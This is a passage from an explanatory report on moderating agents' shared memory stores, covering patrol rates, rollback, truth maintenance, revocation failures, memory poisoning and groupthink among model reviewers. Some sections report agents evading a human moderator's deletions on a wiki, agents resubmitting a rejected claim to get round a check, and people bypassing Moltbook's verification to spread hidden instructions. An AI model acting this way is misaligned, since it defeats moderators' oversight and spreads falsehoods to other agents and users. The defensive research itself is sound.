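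As with admission review, the share of reversals that are mistakes depends on the share of edits that are bad. Suppose 7,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism and the program catches half. It reverses 3,500 bad edits and about 230 good ones, so about 6% of its reversals are mistakes. If only 500 edits were vandalism, it would reverse 250 bad edits and about 250 good ones, and half of its reversals would be mistakes.

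One participant in the discussion suspected that the true rate of false positives was higher, because the reporting procedure would put off new users. The reply was that the 0.25% figure came from a random sample of edits that people had checked, not from complaints. Sampling matters even more for agents, since an agent whose good trace disappears may have finished its task and never find out.

A patrol can also choose what people should review, without removing anything itself. On Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, researchers built a classifier that could catch 89% of vandalism while cutting patrollers' workload by 98%. It relied heavily on who had made an edit, which is a weaker clue in a store where agents can easily get new identities.

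### The race between copying and removal

Removing a trace may not be enough if agents have already copied it. Suppose each bad trace yields *b* copies an hour, rewordings included, and moderators remove each copy at a rate of *m* an hour. A copy then stays up for 1/*m* hours on average and yields *b*/*m* further copies in that time. Those yield (*b*/*m*)² more, and so on. If *b* is smaller than *m*, the total, including the original, is

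1 + *b*/*m* + (*b*/*m*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *b*/*m*).

Multiplying this by the average stay gives the total time that copies are visible to readers, 1/(*m* − *b*) hours. With *b* at 0.5, small changes in the speed of removal change this total a lot.

| Removal rate *m* per hour | Average stay of one copy | Copies in all | Total hours in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 2 | 2 |
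| 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 11 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | No limit | No limit |

When the removal rate falls from 1 to 0.6 per hour, each copy stays up only 40 minutes longer on average, but the number of copies triples and their total time in view rises fivefold.

If *b* is larger than *m*, the trace can spread indefinitely, but moderators still have an *m*/*b* chance of removing it before it does. With *b* at 0.5 and *m* at 0.4, four out of five bad traces would still die out, so the moderators' record would look good even though the fifth spread throughout the store.

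A group can also limit the number of bad copies by slowing the copying. At a removal rate of 0.6, reducing *b* from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the total down from 6 copies to 2, the same total as raising *m* to 1 would give. A warning label might slow copying if agents heed it. A rule that an agent can repeat a claim only with a link to the original might also slow it, and would make the copies easier to find. Decay adds to *m*. If a tenth of all traces disappeared from the store every hour, the total of 6 would fall to about 3.4, but good traces would disappear at the same rate.

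The calculation assumes that moderators find each copy equally fast however many there are, but real moderators have limited capacity. If they can remove 12 traces an hour and *b* is 0.5, then 24 copies produce new ones as fast as the moderators can remove them, and above 24 the number of copies keeps growing. Moderators should therefore remove a fast-copying trace while it is still rare, even if older traces are waiting.

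### What Wikipedia's record shows

The patrol program ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments that showed how much a single program contributes. While ClueBot NG was down, the time taken to reverse edits almost doubled. Others eventually reversed the edits it would have caught, but far more slowly.

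Doubling the removal time halves *m*. On Wikipedia, this roughly doubles the harm, because most vandalism stays on the page where someone put it. In a store where *m* had been 1 and each bad trace produced half a copy an hour, the same slowdown would raise the expected number of copies from 2 to infinity. A store that depends on one patrol program needs a plan for when that program fails, such as switching to admission review until it is running again.

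Deliberate falsehoods that look like ordinary articles are a harder test. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, trusted editors have patrolled new articles, checking 80% of them within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that check. The share rose slowly after that, to 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month, and 1% of the hoaxes lasted more than a year.

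A hoax that had survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. The editors had apparently caught the easy ones, and the rest were better made or harder to find. If editors remove half of the surviving hoaxes in a month, they remove about 2.3% a day. A falsehood that agents copied more than once every 43 days would spread faster than editors removed it, provided the copies were just as hard to spot. So a moderator may do more good by searching old traces than by checking the newest ones a second time.

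Among Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, but 24 hoaxes collected more than 10,000 views each before someone caught them. Hoaxes with more daily readers were caught only slightly sooner, which gives little support to the idea that enough readers will find any error. Some hoaxes had consequences outside Wikipedia. An invented Aboriginal god, "Jar'Edo Wens", appeared as real in at least one non-fiction book.

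These figures probably make Wikipedia look better than it is, because the data don't include hoaxes that nobody has found. They also don't include false statements inside genuine articles, which are closer to most agents' traces.

Kumar and colleagues also asked people to pick the hoax from a pair of articles without searching or following links. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a classifier was right on 86% of the same pairs. People tended to trust well-formatted articles. The classifier could also use the creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before its own article existed. A moderating agent could check the library booking in a similar way, by looking for anything in the store that pointed to an agreement before the note appeared. This check wouldn't be proof, because some hoaxes also had a few earlier mentions,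 often inserted shortly before the article was created by anonymous users who may have been the hoaxers.

### Agents that don't remember being punished

Besides removing bad edits, Wikipedia editors warn and block people who keep making them, and many of those people remember the warning. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a sanction requires an AI system to detect it, connect it to a particular behaviour and adjust what it does afterwards. An agent that starts each session without its earlier memories can't do this unless it is told about the sanction again.

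Johnson therefore argues that the store has to enforce sanctions itself. The proposed penalties escalate from a warning to a limit on how often the agent can write, then suspension, then a ban. The program that controls the store applies them whether or not the agent knows. Agents and their operators can look up an agent's status. For the more severe penalties, the protocol also notifies the operator, who can remember the penalty and repair the agent. None of this has had a real test, but refusing an agent's traces should work regardless of what the agent remembers.

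Punishment also makes little sense if the agent is broken. Johnson would quarantine such agents for a limited time, giving their votes less weight and putting their traces in a low-priority queue. Random errors would suggest a fault, while errors that depend on the quality of the traces would suggest bad intent. This distinction seems unreliable, because an honest agent that relies on a bad source will also make systematic errors.

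An agent can exploit a forgiving record by staying idle while its bad history fades. In Johnson's simulation, the evidence behind an inactive agent's reputation fades by 1% a round, with a half-life of about 69 rounds. An agent with counts of 3 good outcomes and 12 bad ones has a score of 0.2. Three good contributions would raise its score to 6/18, or 0.33. If it first stayed idle for 230 rounds, its counts would shrink to 0.3 and 1.2, and the same three contributions would raise its score to 3.3/4.5, or 0.73. To prevent this, a group could keep serious violations on a separate record that doesn't fade.

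More fundamentally, an agent can follow every rule of conduct and still write falsehoods. Johnson's survey *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026) screened 160 papers on platforms such as Wikipedia, Reddit and Stack Overflow to see which of the platforms' defences would carry over to agents. Its central conclusion is that conduct rules alone can't deal with hallucinations, and that a store without external verification will accumulate false knowledge. An agent that invented the library booking in good faith would have broken no such rule, so a moderator has to check the claim as well as the writer's behaviour.

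Agents can also respond to moderation. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents writing on a dormant German wiki noticed a human moderator's deletions and preserved the deleted content.

### Cheap identities and false moderators

A ban achieves little if the agent's operator can open another account in a minute. Limits on writing have the same weakness, since even a strict limit of five traces an hour per account would let an operator with 100 accounts write 500 an hour.

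Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows that the number of registered accounts can be a poor measure of a network's size. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site claimed roughly 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it in March 2026. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts from the site over 40 days ending that month and found 120,811 different authors. Agents that only read or commented would account for part of the gap. Security researchers at Zenity Labs concluded that the site was a relatively small network, probably amplified by people running many accounts, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*.

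Creating an account there took one request and no login, but a human then had to confirm the agent by email and with a post on X. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people got round this check to send spam and hidden instructions in bulk.

One remedy is to limit what new accounts can do. Johnson's protocol queues their traces for closer scrutiny and doesn't let the accounts review or challenge anything. Another is to apply limits and bans to the operator, who is harder to replace than an account. Both remedies need someone to check identities, and both slow down honest newcomers trying to correct a mistake.

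Identities can also be stolen or faked. According to TechRadar, journalists reported four days after Moltbook's launch that a misconfigured database let anyone take over any agent's account. The site closed the hole and replaced all the agents' access keys. Separately, the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly obtained a verified account in the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to The News International's *Humans are crashing social network built for AI bots*.

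Neither report mentions a false moderator, but anyone who could pose as any agent could have posed as a moderator. A message such as "The moderators have withdrawn the fire warning" would do harm even if the warning were still in the store. To prevent this, a store can keep each trace's status in a field that only the controlling program can change, and agents can check any message about moderation against that field. The controlling program still has to verify who is asking for a removal, because an attacker with a moderator's stolen key would get past the agents' check too.

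### Moderation on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents could filter one another's posts through votes, communities and rules, but they hardly used these tools. Zerhoudi and colleagues found downvotes on only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments. Upvotes were also rare, but about 170 times as many comments had an upvote as had a downvote. On Reddit, whose design Moltbook copied, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. Access keys and other secrets that agents had posted to Moltbook stayed up, and Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the failure of these filters.

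The agents may have been less indifferent than the vote counts suggest, because the Zenity researchers found that the site cancelled upvotes when new votes came in. The site also had some screening besides voting, since the records mark 10% of posts and 1.1% of comments as spam.

Two earlier studies did find agents enforcing norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), named after the software that most of the site's agents ran on, found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, also found agents objecting to breaches of a community's norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, classified only 0.01% of the relations they examined as conflicts. The studies measured different things, so it is hard to say how common objections were. Even when an agent objects in a reply,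 the post stays up, and a later agent may read it without the reply.

The agents' behaviour depended a lot on their instructions. By default, each agent fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to the site's instructions and compared activity before and after. Fixed limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Other things changed on the site during those weeks, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but the pattern suggests that designers who want agents to flag bad traces should make flagging an explicit step in the agents' routine.

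Letting agents flag bad traces might produce many thoughtless flags. The agents commented readily, but 64.6% of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues classified had no argumentative connection to the post above them. Agents would therefore need to support each flag with something a moderator can check, such as the sentence in the source that contradicts the trace.

Checking posts after publication can also be too slow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. On Moltbook, the median time from a post to its first comment was 55 seconds. A patrol that checked 80% of new posts within an hour, as Wikipedia's does with new articles, would reach many of them after other agents had read and answered them. Posts that agents act on straight away would therefore need to be checked before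 publication, either through admission review or by an automatic patrol during a short delay.

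## Undoing a bad trace and what was built on it

Removing the false note about the library doesn't undo the chair order and the posters that were based on it. Some ways of undoing that later work destroy far more good work than others.

### Reverting, restoring and withdrawing

Suppose the false note enters the store at noon and an agent discovers the error at 8 p.m. At 42 traces an hour, agents have written 336 more traces by then, and ten of them are based on the note.

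| Action | What it undoes | Good work it loses | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the page | Every edit to that page since noon | Later edits to the same page | Traces on other pages that rest on the note |
| Restore a snapshot (a complete copy of the store from one moment) | Everything written since noon | 326 traces that had nothing to do with the note | Whatever agents did outside the store |
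| Withdraw the claim with its dependents | The note and the traces recorded as resting on it | Traces that could have stood on other support | Traces whose link to the note nobody recorded |

After restoring a snapshot, the group could review the 326 unrelated traces and put the good ones back. At five minutes each, that would take one reviewer about 27 hours. Restoring also deletes the record that the note was false, because that record was made after noon, so the same agent may well repeat the mistake.

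Restoring a snapshot is still better when nobody can tell which traces the error has affected, or when the store itself is damaged. *MemTxn* (2026) points out that a single memory update can change several records in storage, such as versions, pointers and event records. If the update stops halfway, those records may become inconsistent, and deleting one note won't repair them.

Whatever the group restores, it has to decide what information to keep. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that claims about the state of the world can become stale once a system has gone back to an earlier state. For example, once someone has cancelled an order for chairs, the note "the chairs are on their way" is wrong, but the lesson "check the email before booking" is still worth keeping. Most designers haven't addressed this question yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with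 persistent memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

### Restoring the data but keeping the belief

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a rollback that fails. An agent that manages servers briefly loses contact with a database and concludes that it has crashed. It shuts the database down and notes that all traffic should go elsewhere. An operator restarts the database, but the agent's notes still describe a crash, so the agent shuts it down again.

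He and Yu distinguish a physical rollback, which restores the data or the machine, from a semantic rollback, which also removes the false belief and the beliefs derived from it. They compared the two in a simulation in which five agents managed 100 services and received false reports of crashes. The agents made an average of 6.4 further errors per failure after a physical rollback alone, and 0.15 after a semantic rollback as well.

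Those figures come from a single recorded run. He and Yu did not keep the random seed or the exact prompts, and they call the results illustrative. The direction of the effect is plausible, since an agent that still thinks a database has crashed has good reason to act on that belief, but a designer shouldn't count on a fortyfold improvement.

### Truth maintenance

Researchers worked out how to remove a belief and its consequences long before language models existed. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stored each belief with its justifications. When a justification lost its support, the system relabelled the beliefs that depended on it, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *PACMI*. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version instead labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions it rested on, so a program could hold several incompatible views at once and compare them.

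A justification is a set of traces or sources that together are enough to support a trace. One trace can have several justifications, and it stands as long as one of them does. To withdraw a false trace, the store can follow four steps:

1. Mark the false trace as withdrawn.
2. Strike out every justification that includes a withdrawn trace.
3. Withdraw every trace that has no justification left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

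In the library case, five traces might look like this.

| Trace | Content | Recorded justifications | After the withdrawal of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The library has agreed to host 100 people | A misread email | Withdrawn |
| B | The event's address is the library's | A | Withdrawn |
| C | The group will pay nothing for a venue | A alone, or a sponsor's promise to pay for any hall | Kept |
| D | The chairs should go to the library's address | B | Withdrawn |
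| E | "Saturday's venue is settled" | The writer's own observation | Kept, wrongly |

The first pass removes A wherever it appears as a justification. B then has no justification left and is removed, while C stays because it still has the sponsor's promise. The second pass removes D, which had rested on B. A search for traces that cite A directly would have missed D. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which applies the same idea to conversations, reports that one-step searches miss indirect dependents like this. Following the links to the end is fast, and in the paper's tests a retraction query took less than a millionth of a second.

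C survives only because either justification is enough by itself. If it had needed both A and the sponsor's promise, it would have been withdrawn too. A bare list of sources doesn't show whether C needs both or just one. He and Yu therefore withdraw C along with the others and ask a model to derive it again from the sponsor's promise alone. C returns only if it still follows. This is slower, but it also catches a trace whose wording includes part of the falsehood.

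Loops of support can defeat the four steps, and agents that repeat and cite one another could easily create them. Suppose B also cites D as support. When the store withdraws A, B and D still support each other, so both survive with no support from outside the loop. The store can avoid this by starting from outside sources such as emails and documents, marking every trace that they support directly or through other marked traces, and withdrawing the rest.

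### The missing link

The procedure misses E because the agent that wrote it had read A but didn't say so. Agents in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark often left such copying undeclared. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm missing links do. In long simulated chats, an assistant checked whether objects such as software libraries passed verification, and remembered the verdicts. Later, the user might mention that someone had revoked a signing key. Everything built on that key now failed verification, but the user's message named only the key.

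With a memory that stored each verdict as a separate fact, the assistant published 62% of the objects whose failure was further up the chain, even though every one of those verdicts had been true when it was stored. The researchers' system, Tether, records the exact versions each verdict depends on and withdraws the verdict when any of them fails. With Tether, the assistant published 0.3% of these objects. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure, which is close to restoring a snapshot, was just as safe but required 32% more checks.

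Tether did much worse when the user stated the dependencies in a different session from the verdict. The share of failing objects published rose to 9.4% when the dependencies came earlier and 22.1% when they came later. In that experiment, the assistant published one of 370 failing objects whose recorded chain was complete, and 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. Weaker models left more gaps, and with one small Qwen model keeping the memory, the share published was 30% even when users stated dependencies alongside verdicts. So the best time to record a link is when an agent writes the trace and can still see its reasons.

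When nobody recorded the links between statements, a group can search for them by meaning. *TRACE* (2026) has a model propose earlier statements that new evidence might have undermined, then checks each pair against the original observations. Both steps depend on a model's judgement, so the method may miss some dependent statements. A log of which agents opened A would narrow the search for E, since only an agent that had seen A or one of its copies could have restated A.

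### Withdraw first, then rebuild

Agents keep reading records while the affected ones are being rebuilt. MemoRepair, the system described in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), therefore takes every affected record out of use before it tries to repair any of them. It returns a rebuilt record to use only if the record passes a check and everything it depends on has also returned.

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems. After someone deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool, those systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records available to agents. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees as long as the record of dependencies is complete. It put back only 5 to 45% of the records it had classed as repairable, depending on the test and the kind of change. Even trying every possible repair recovered little more. A group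 that withdraws a claim with many dependents should therefore expect to redo much of the dependent work rather than just recheck it.

### Recording a claim before acting on it

The chair order is harder to undo than the poster text because the supplier may refuse to cancel it. One remedy is to stop agents from acting on a claim until the store has accepted it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the Correlated Promotion Benchmark) borrows the idea of a database transaction, in which a set of changes stays provisional until the system commits it.

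In MemTX, an agent first writes a claim, such as that a customer's order qualifies for a refund, as a draft that other agents can't see by default. Before committing the claim, the system checks the writer's confidence or the source's authority, whether the claim has expired, whether it conflicts with another claim, and whether anything it depends on is about to be invalidated. The system blocks irreversible actions, such as paying the refund, while relevant drafts are still pending.

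If a committed claim later turns out to be false, MemTX finds the items recorded as depending on it and handles each by type. It revokes beliefs and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. If an action is still reversible, such as an order for chairs, MemTX logs an obligation to reverse it but doesn't carry out the reversal itself. It records irreversible actions as harm that has already happened.

The researchers tested MemTX against eight other methods on 90 invented cases, using five models. With four of the models, MemTX handled more cases correctly than any other method, between 81% and 96%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it handled 76% correctly, which was not statistically different from the 78% for a rival system to which the researchers had added cascading revocation. In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, MemTX caused no wrongful refunds with any model, while the same rival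 caused harm in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.5. Removing the cascade from MemTX lowered its score on the main cases by about 11 percentage points.

These results probably overstate MemTX's advantage, because Li and colleagues designed the test cases around the failures it addresses and reimplemented most of the competing systems themselves. Even in its strictest form, the gate requires only that the store contain some fully validated belief; the action need not be based on one. The tests with language models mostly used a looser form.

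The most useful result may be that every method failed, with every model, on all the harder cases in which an agent copied private material into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5 didn't declare where the text had come from, so MemTX had no link to follow, just as the store had none for E. Agents also bypassed a correct rejection of an outdated claim by resubmitting the claim in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late.

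### Copies that deletion doesn't reach

A false trace can survive in places the shared store doesn't control. An agent may have saved it in its private memory, as did the agent that reopened a malicious address after 46 hours. An agent in the middle of a task also has the trace in its context, the text it is working from, and deleting the original doesn't change that text.

Memory systems create further copies by design. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test run in which a model wrote 967 new memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, any of which might paraphrase or summarise an older memory. Backups also keep deleted text, and one version of Mem0 wrote the text of a deleted memory into its history table. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that information can also persist in later messages that refer to it only indirectly.

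*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent can recover from a summary after the original message is deleted. The researchers gave an agent an invented secret code, let its memory system summarize the message, and then deleted the message. When asked directly, a small Qwen model still gave the code in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had never received the code never produced it. Deleting the summary as well, or rebuilding it without the code, reduced recovery to zero, but the researchers had a complete record of which messages had gone into the summary.

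Three models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99% of cases when its parts remained in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. A false claim might return in a similar way if its parts remain in different agents' notes, such as Saturday's address in one and the capacity of the library's hall in another.

Deletion can also look more effective than it is. In *MemCut* (2026), deleting the passages that disclosed a fact lowered the share of questions the assistant answered correctly by 12 to 50 points, but someone probing the memory could still recover 85 to 99% of the facts. When a model chose what else to delete, 39 to 76% were still recoverable. The paper is about privacy, so its test is whether information can be found at all. Cleaning up a false trace is less demanding, because the trace does harm only if an agent comes across it and believes it.

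A store could reach the copies by notifying every agent that has opened the withdrawn trace. Some agents won't see the notice in time, so an agent should also check the current status of the traces it is relying on before it takes an action it can't undo. An agent whose context is full of the false information may do better to start again with a fresh context.

### Revocations that stores don't enforce

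Many memory systems mark a superseded fact as no longer valid instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five of these systems, Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee, kept such facts away from agents. Each system received an old policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed agents to export personal data to outside vendors and the new one forbade it. An agent then asked the memory an ordinary question and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

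No system enforced revocation in every case. When the change arrived as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee never recorded that the old policy was no longer in force. Zep often recorded it but didn't pass this on to the application. Graphiti could show that a policy was marked as revoked, but by default it still returned that policy and ranked it above the replacement. Mem0 did the same with policies that the researchers had marked directly, but only after they switched off its default filter.

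In the tests on Graphiti and on mem0 without its filter, the agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The researchers then tried several defences.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that keeps revoked records out of search results | 0% |

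The instruction had little effect because the agents received only the text of the two policies, without the marks or dates. More capable models were no safer. Rates also varied widely around the average from one scenario to another. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when their instructions didn't forbid it and in 12.9% when they did, although the two groups of scenarios differed in other ways too.

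The filter had a perfect score only while agents didn't write to the store. Shen and colleagues took runs on Graphiti in which an agent had followed the revoked policy, and they saved the agent's decision as an ordinary record. With the filter still on, later agents took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of these runs, because nothing marked the saved decision as invalid. When the decisions instead went through Graphiti's normal process for taking in text, the store kept only 12% of them, and later agents took the unsafe action in 7.5 to 12.8% of runs. A recorded link from the decision to the policy would have let the store withdraw the decision along with the policy.

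Asking another agent to review the decision hardly helped either. The reviewer worked from its own question and didn't see the first agent's proposal, but it searched the same store. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs. Filtering every agent's reads eliminated unsafe actions by both agents.

### Deleting a falsehood or leaving it beside its correction

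Deleting a bad trace is simple, and no agent can misread it afterward. But deletion also removes the evidence that the claim failed, which a visible correction would keep for the next agent that misreads the same email. An agent that finds a true claim beside a false one is much less likely to repeat only the false one.

An outdated memory can still answer questions about the past. *PACMI* gives the example of a user who has moved from Sydney to San Francisco. The old address shouldn't affect today's restaurant recommendations, but it is the right answer if someone asks where the user used to live. The system therefore gives each memory one of four states: active, in need of verification, of historical interest only, or superseded. It favours active memories for questions about the present and old ones for questions about the past.

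Marking a bad trace doesn't help if readers miss the mark or ignore it. Scientific journals usually leave a retracted paper available with a notice attached. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in the biomedical literature that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% of them acknowledged the retraction. The figure leaves out authors who saw the notice and dropped the paper, so it doesn't show how often notices fail. But an author who works from an old download, or copies a reference from another article, may never see the notice. Similarly, an agent with a private copy of the library note may never see its correction.

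A sensible default is to keep the false trace on record but have ordinary searches return the correction instead. An agent would then find "The library has not agreed to host us, and an earlier note saying it had was wrong" rather than two claims of equal standing. Leaked passwords and personal data are an exception, because keeping them at all does harm.

The store also needs an explicit record of which trace replaces which. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looked for conflicting facts and withheld the older one. When dates were missing, an early version inferred the order from the search ranking. In one system it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The revised guard keeps both facts and reports the conflict when the order is unknown.

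### Undoing a mistaken rollback

Rollbacks can be mistaken too. Suppose the library's manager writes the next morning to say that the booking was valid after all. If the group has deleted A, B and D, somebody has to reconstruct them. To reverse a rollback, the group needs an audit log, a record agents can add to but not alter. For each withdrawal, the log should record who asked for it and why, what evidence they had, which traces were withdrawn, and the previous state of each. If the store rewrites a trace, the log should keep the old wording.

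*Memory Poisoning Propagation and Repair Mechanism in Multi-Agent Collaborative Environments* describes a method that detects poisoned memories and then isolates or rewrites them. It reports that misbehaviour fell from 15.6% to 2.3%, but doesn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of detection and isolation. Any detector will sometimes flag a good memory, and if that memory is rewritten without keeping a copy of the original, it can't be restored.

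B and D should not return automatically when A is reinstated, because the organisers may have changed the address overnight for another reason. Restoring A and then rechecking which traces have support is safer. Tether does this every time an agent reads, so a withdrawn verdict becomes usable again once all its support stands. When Wang and colleagues instead stored the withdrawals permanently in the memory, the share of failing objects published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model maintaining the memory treated the stored values as evidence.

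A withdrawal can also have dependents. After the group withdrew A, an agent may have booked the town hall because there was no venue. That booking depends on the withdrawal, so the store should record the link and, if somebody reverses the withdrawal, flag the booking for review so that the group doesn't end up with two halls for Saturday.

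## How influence among reviewers produces groupthink

The reviewers who decide what to admit, remove or restore often see each other's opinions before they give their own. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word groupthink for the way members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives. One of his examples was the American decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A language model can follow its peers without anything like this wish for harmony, so for a shared store it makes sense to use the word more broadly, for any agreement that comes from influence among members and not from separate assessment of the evidence.

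In the final verdicts, groupthink looks the same as errors that reviewers shared before they communicated, like those of Kohli's nine judges. A designer can tell the two apart by recording each reviewer's judgement before any discussion. If two of five reviewers accept the false note about the library beforehand and all five accept it afterwards, influence spread the error to the other three.

### How votes cast in turn go wrong

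Influence can mislead a group even when every member reasons sensibly. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the information cascade, in which people who can see others' earlier choices have good reason to ignore their own evidence.

Suppose reviewers vote one after another on a trace that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier votes, but not the reasons for them. The first reviewer follows its own signal. If the second reviewer's signal disagrees with the first vote, the evidence is tied, and we assume reviewers break ties by following their own signals. Each of the first two votes therefore reveals that reviewer's signal.

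If the first two votes are both to accept, a third reviewer whose signal says "reject" has two signals against one and votes to accept. The fourth reviewer can't infer the third's signal from that vote, so it is in the same position, as is every reviewer after it. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer follows its own signal.

A pair of signals is right twice with probability 0.49, wrong twice with probability 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. Since a split restarts the process, the probability that the group eventually locks into the wrong answer is

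0.09 + 0.42 × 0.09 + 0.42² × 0.09 + … = 0.09 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.155.

Adding voters can't lower this figure, because votes cast after the lock-in add no information. When votes are hidden, every signal contributes to the result. The table gives the probability that the majority is wrong.

| Number of votes | Open, in turn | Concealed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.160 | 0.099 |
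| 25 | 0.155 | 0.017 |

Hiding votes makes no difference with three reviewers and little with five, but when a panel of 25 votes openly, most of its members add nothing. The result also depends on how reviewers break ties. If they tossed a coin instead of following their own signal, the probability of a wrong lock-in would rise to 0.247. If they sided with the earlier vote, it would be 0.3, because every later reviewer would copy the first.

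A unanimous open vote is much weaker evidence than it looks. Nine independent votes to accept would put the odds that a trace is true at about 2,000 to 1. In a cascade, only the first two votes carry information, so the odds are 5.4 to 1. This makes a cascade fairly easy to break. A reviewer who opens the library's email and reads it correctly 90% of the time has stronger evidence than all nine votes together. But the reviewer has to show the others the relevant sentence, because a bare "reject" would look like one more weak signal.

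### Language models and false majorities

Language models give up right answers when their peers disagree, although they don't calculate odds in this way. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models. Each model answered alone, then again after a conversation in which other agents argued for the same plausible wrong answer. In some conversations the other agents had no assigned roles. In others, one was assigned to state the falsehood, others to add invented details, agreement or expert jargon, and one to express doubt before accepting it.

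The researchers asked for the second answer either immediately or after the agent had condensed the conversation into a memory and could use only that memory. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | No roles, answer at once | No roles, answer from memory | Roles, answer at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 3 | 31 |
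| GPT-4o | 46 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53 | 49 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67 | 48 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 85 | 99 |

The middle column may matter most for a shared store, because it shows what an agent still believes when it returns to the subject. GPT-5 recovered almost completely, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of its false beliefs. The table omits the combination of roles and memory because the published figures for it conflict. The paper reports that GPT-5 lost only 1.7% of its right answers in that condition, which would put its error rate at 19% at most, but it also reports an error rate of 39%.

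Peers without roles had more influence as their number grew, up to about seven. Peers with roles were most persuasive in a group of six, and in groups of nine or more the agent made fewer errors than it had alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agent gives less weight to peers who seem too well coordinated. All these peers followed a script, so the experiment measures how easily a false majority sways a model, but not how often honest reviewers form one.

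In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent promoted an invented claim to five honest agents, who had no instructions to favour it. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. Agents that accepted the claim also published articles supporting it.

When asked alone, none of the ten models accepted more than 9.1% of the 540 claims. By the last round, honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 35.1%. Its groups mostly ended up in agreement. The five honest agents unanimously accepted 31.8% of the claims, which accounts for about nine in ten individual acceptances. In tests on two smaller models, the researchers silenced the promoter halfway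 through, and five rounds later acceptance had moved by less than one percentage point.

Some of this agreement probably came from agents reading the same false articles rather than from groupthink. Every agent could find the promoter's articles, and acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied debates in which no agent was lying. Two or three agents running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B debated questions for five rounds. On common-sense questions where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, pairs of Llama agents failed to agree on the right answer by the end in 86% of cases, and groups of three failed in 49%. These failures include debates that ended in disagreement, so the agent that was right hadn't always given in.

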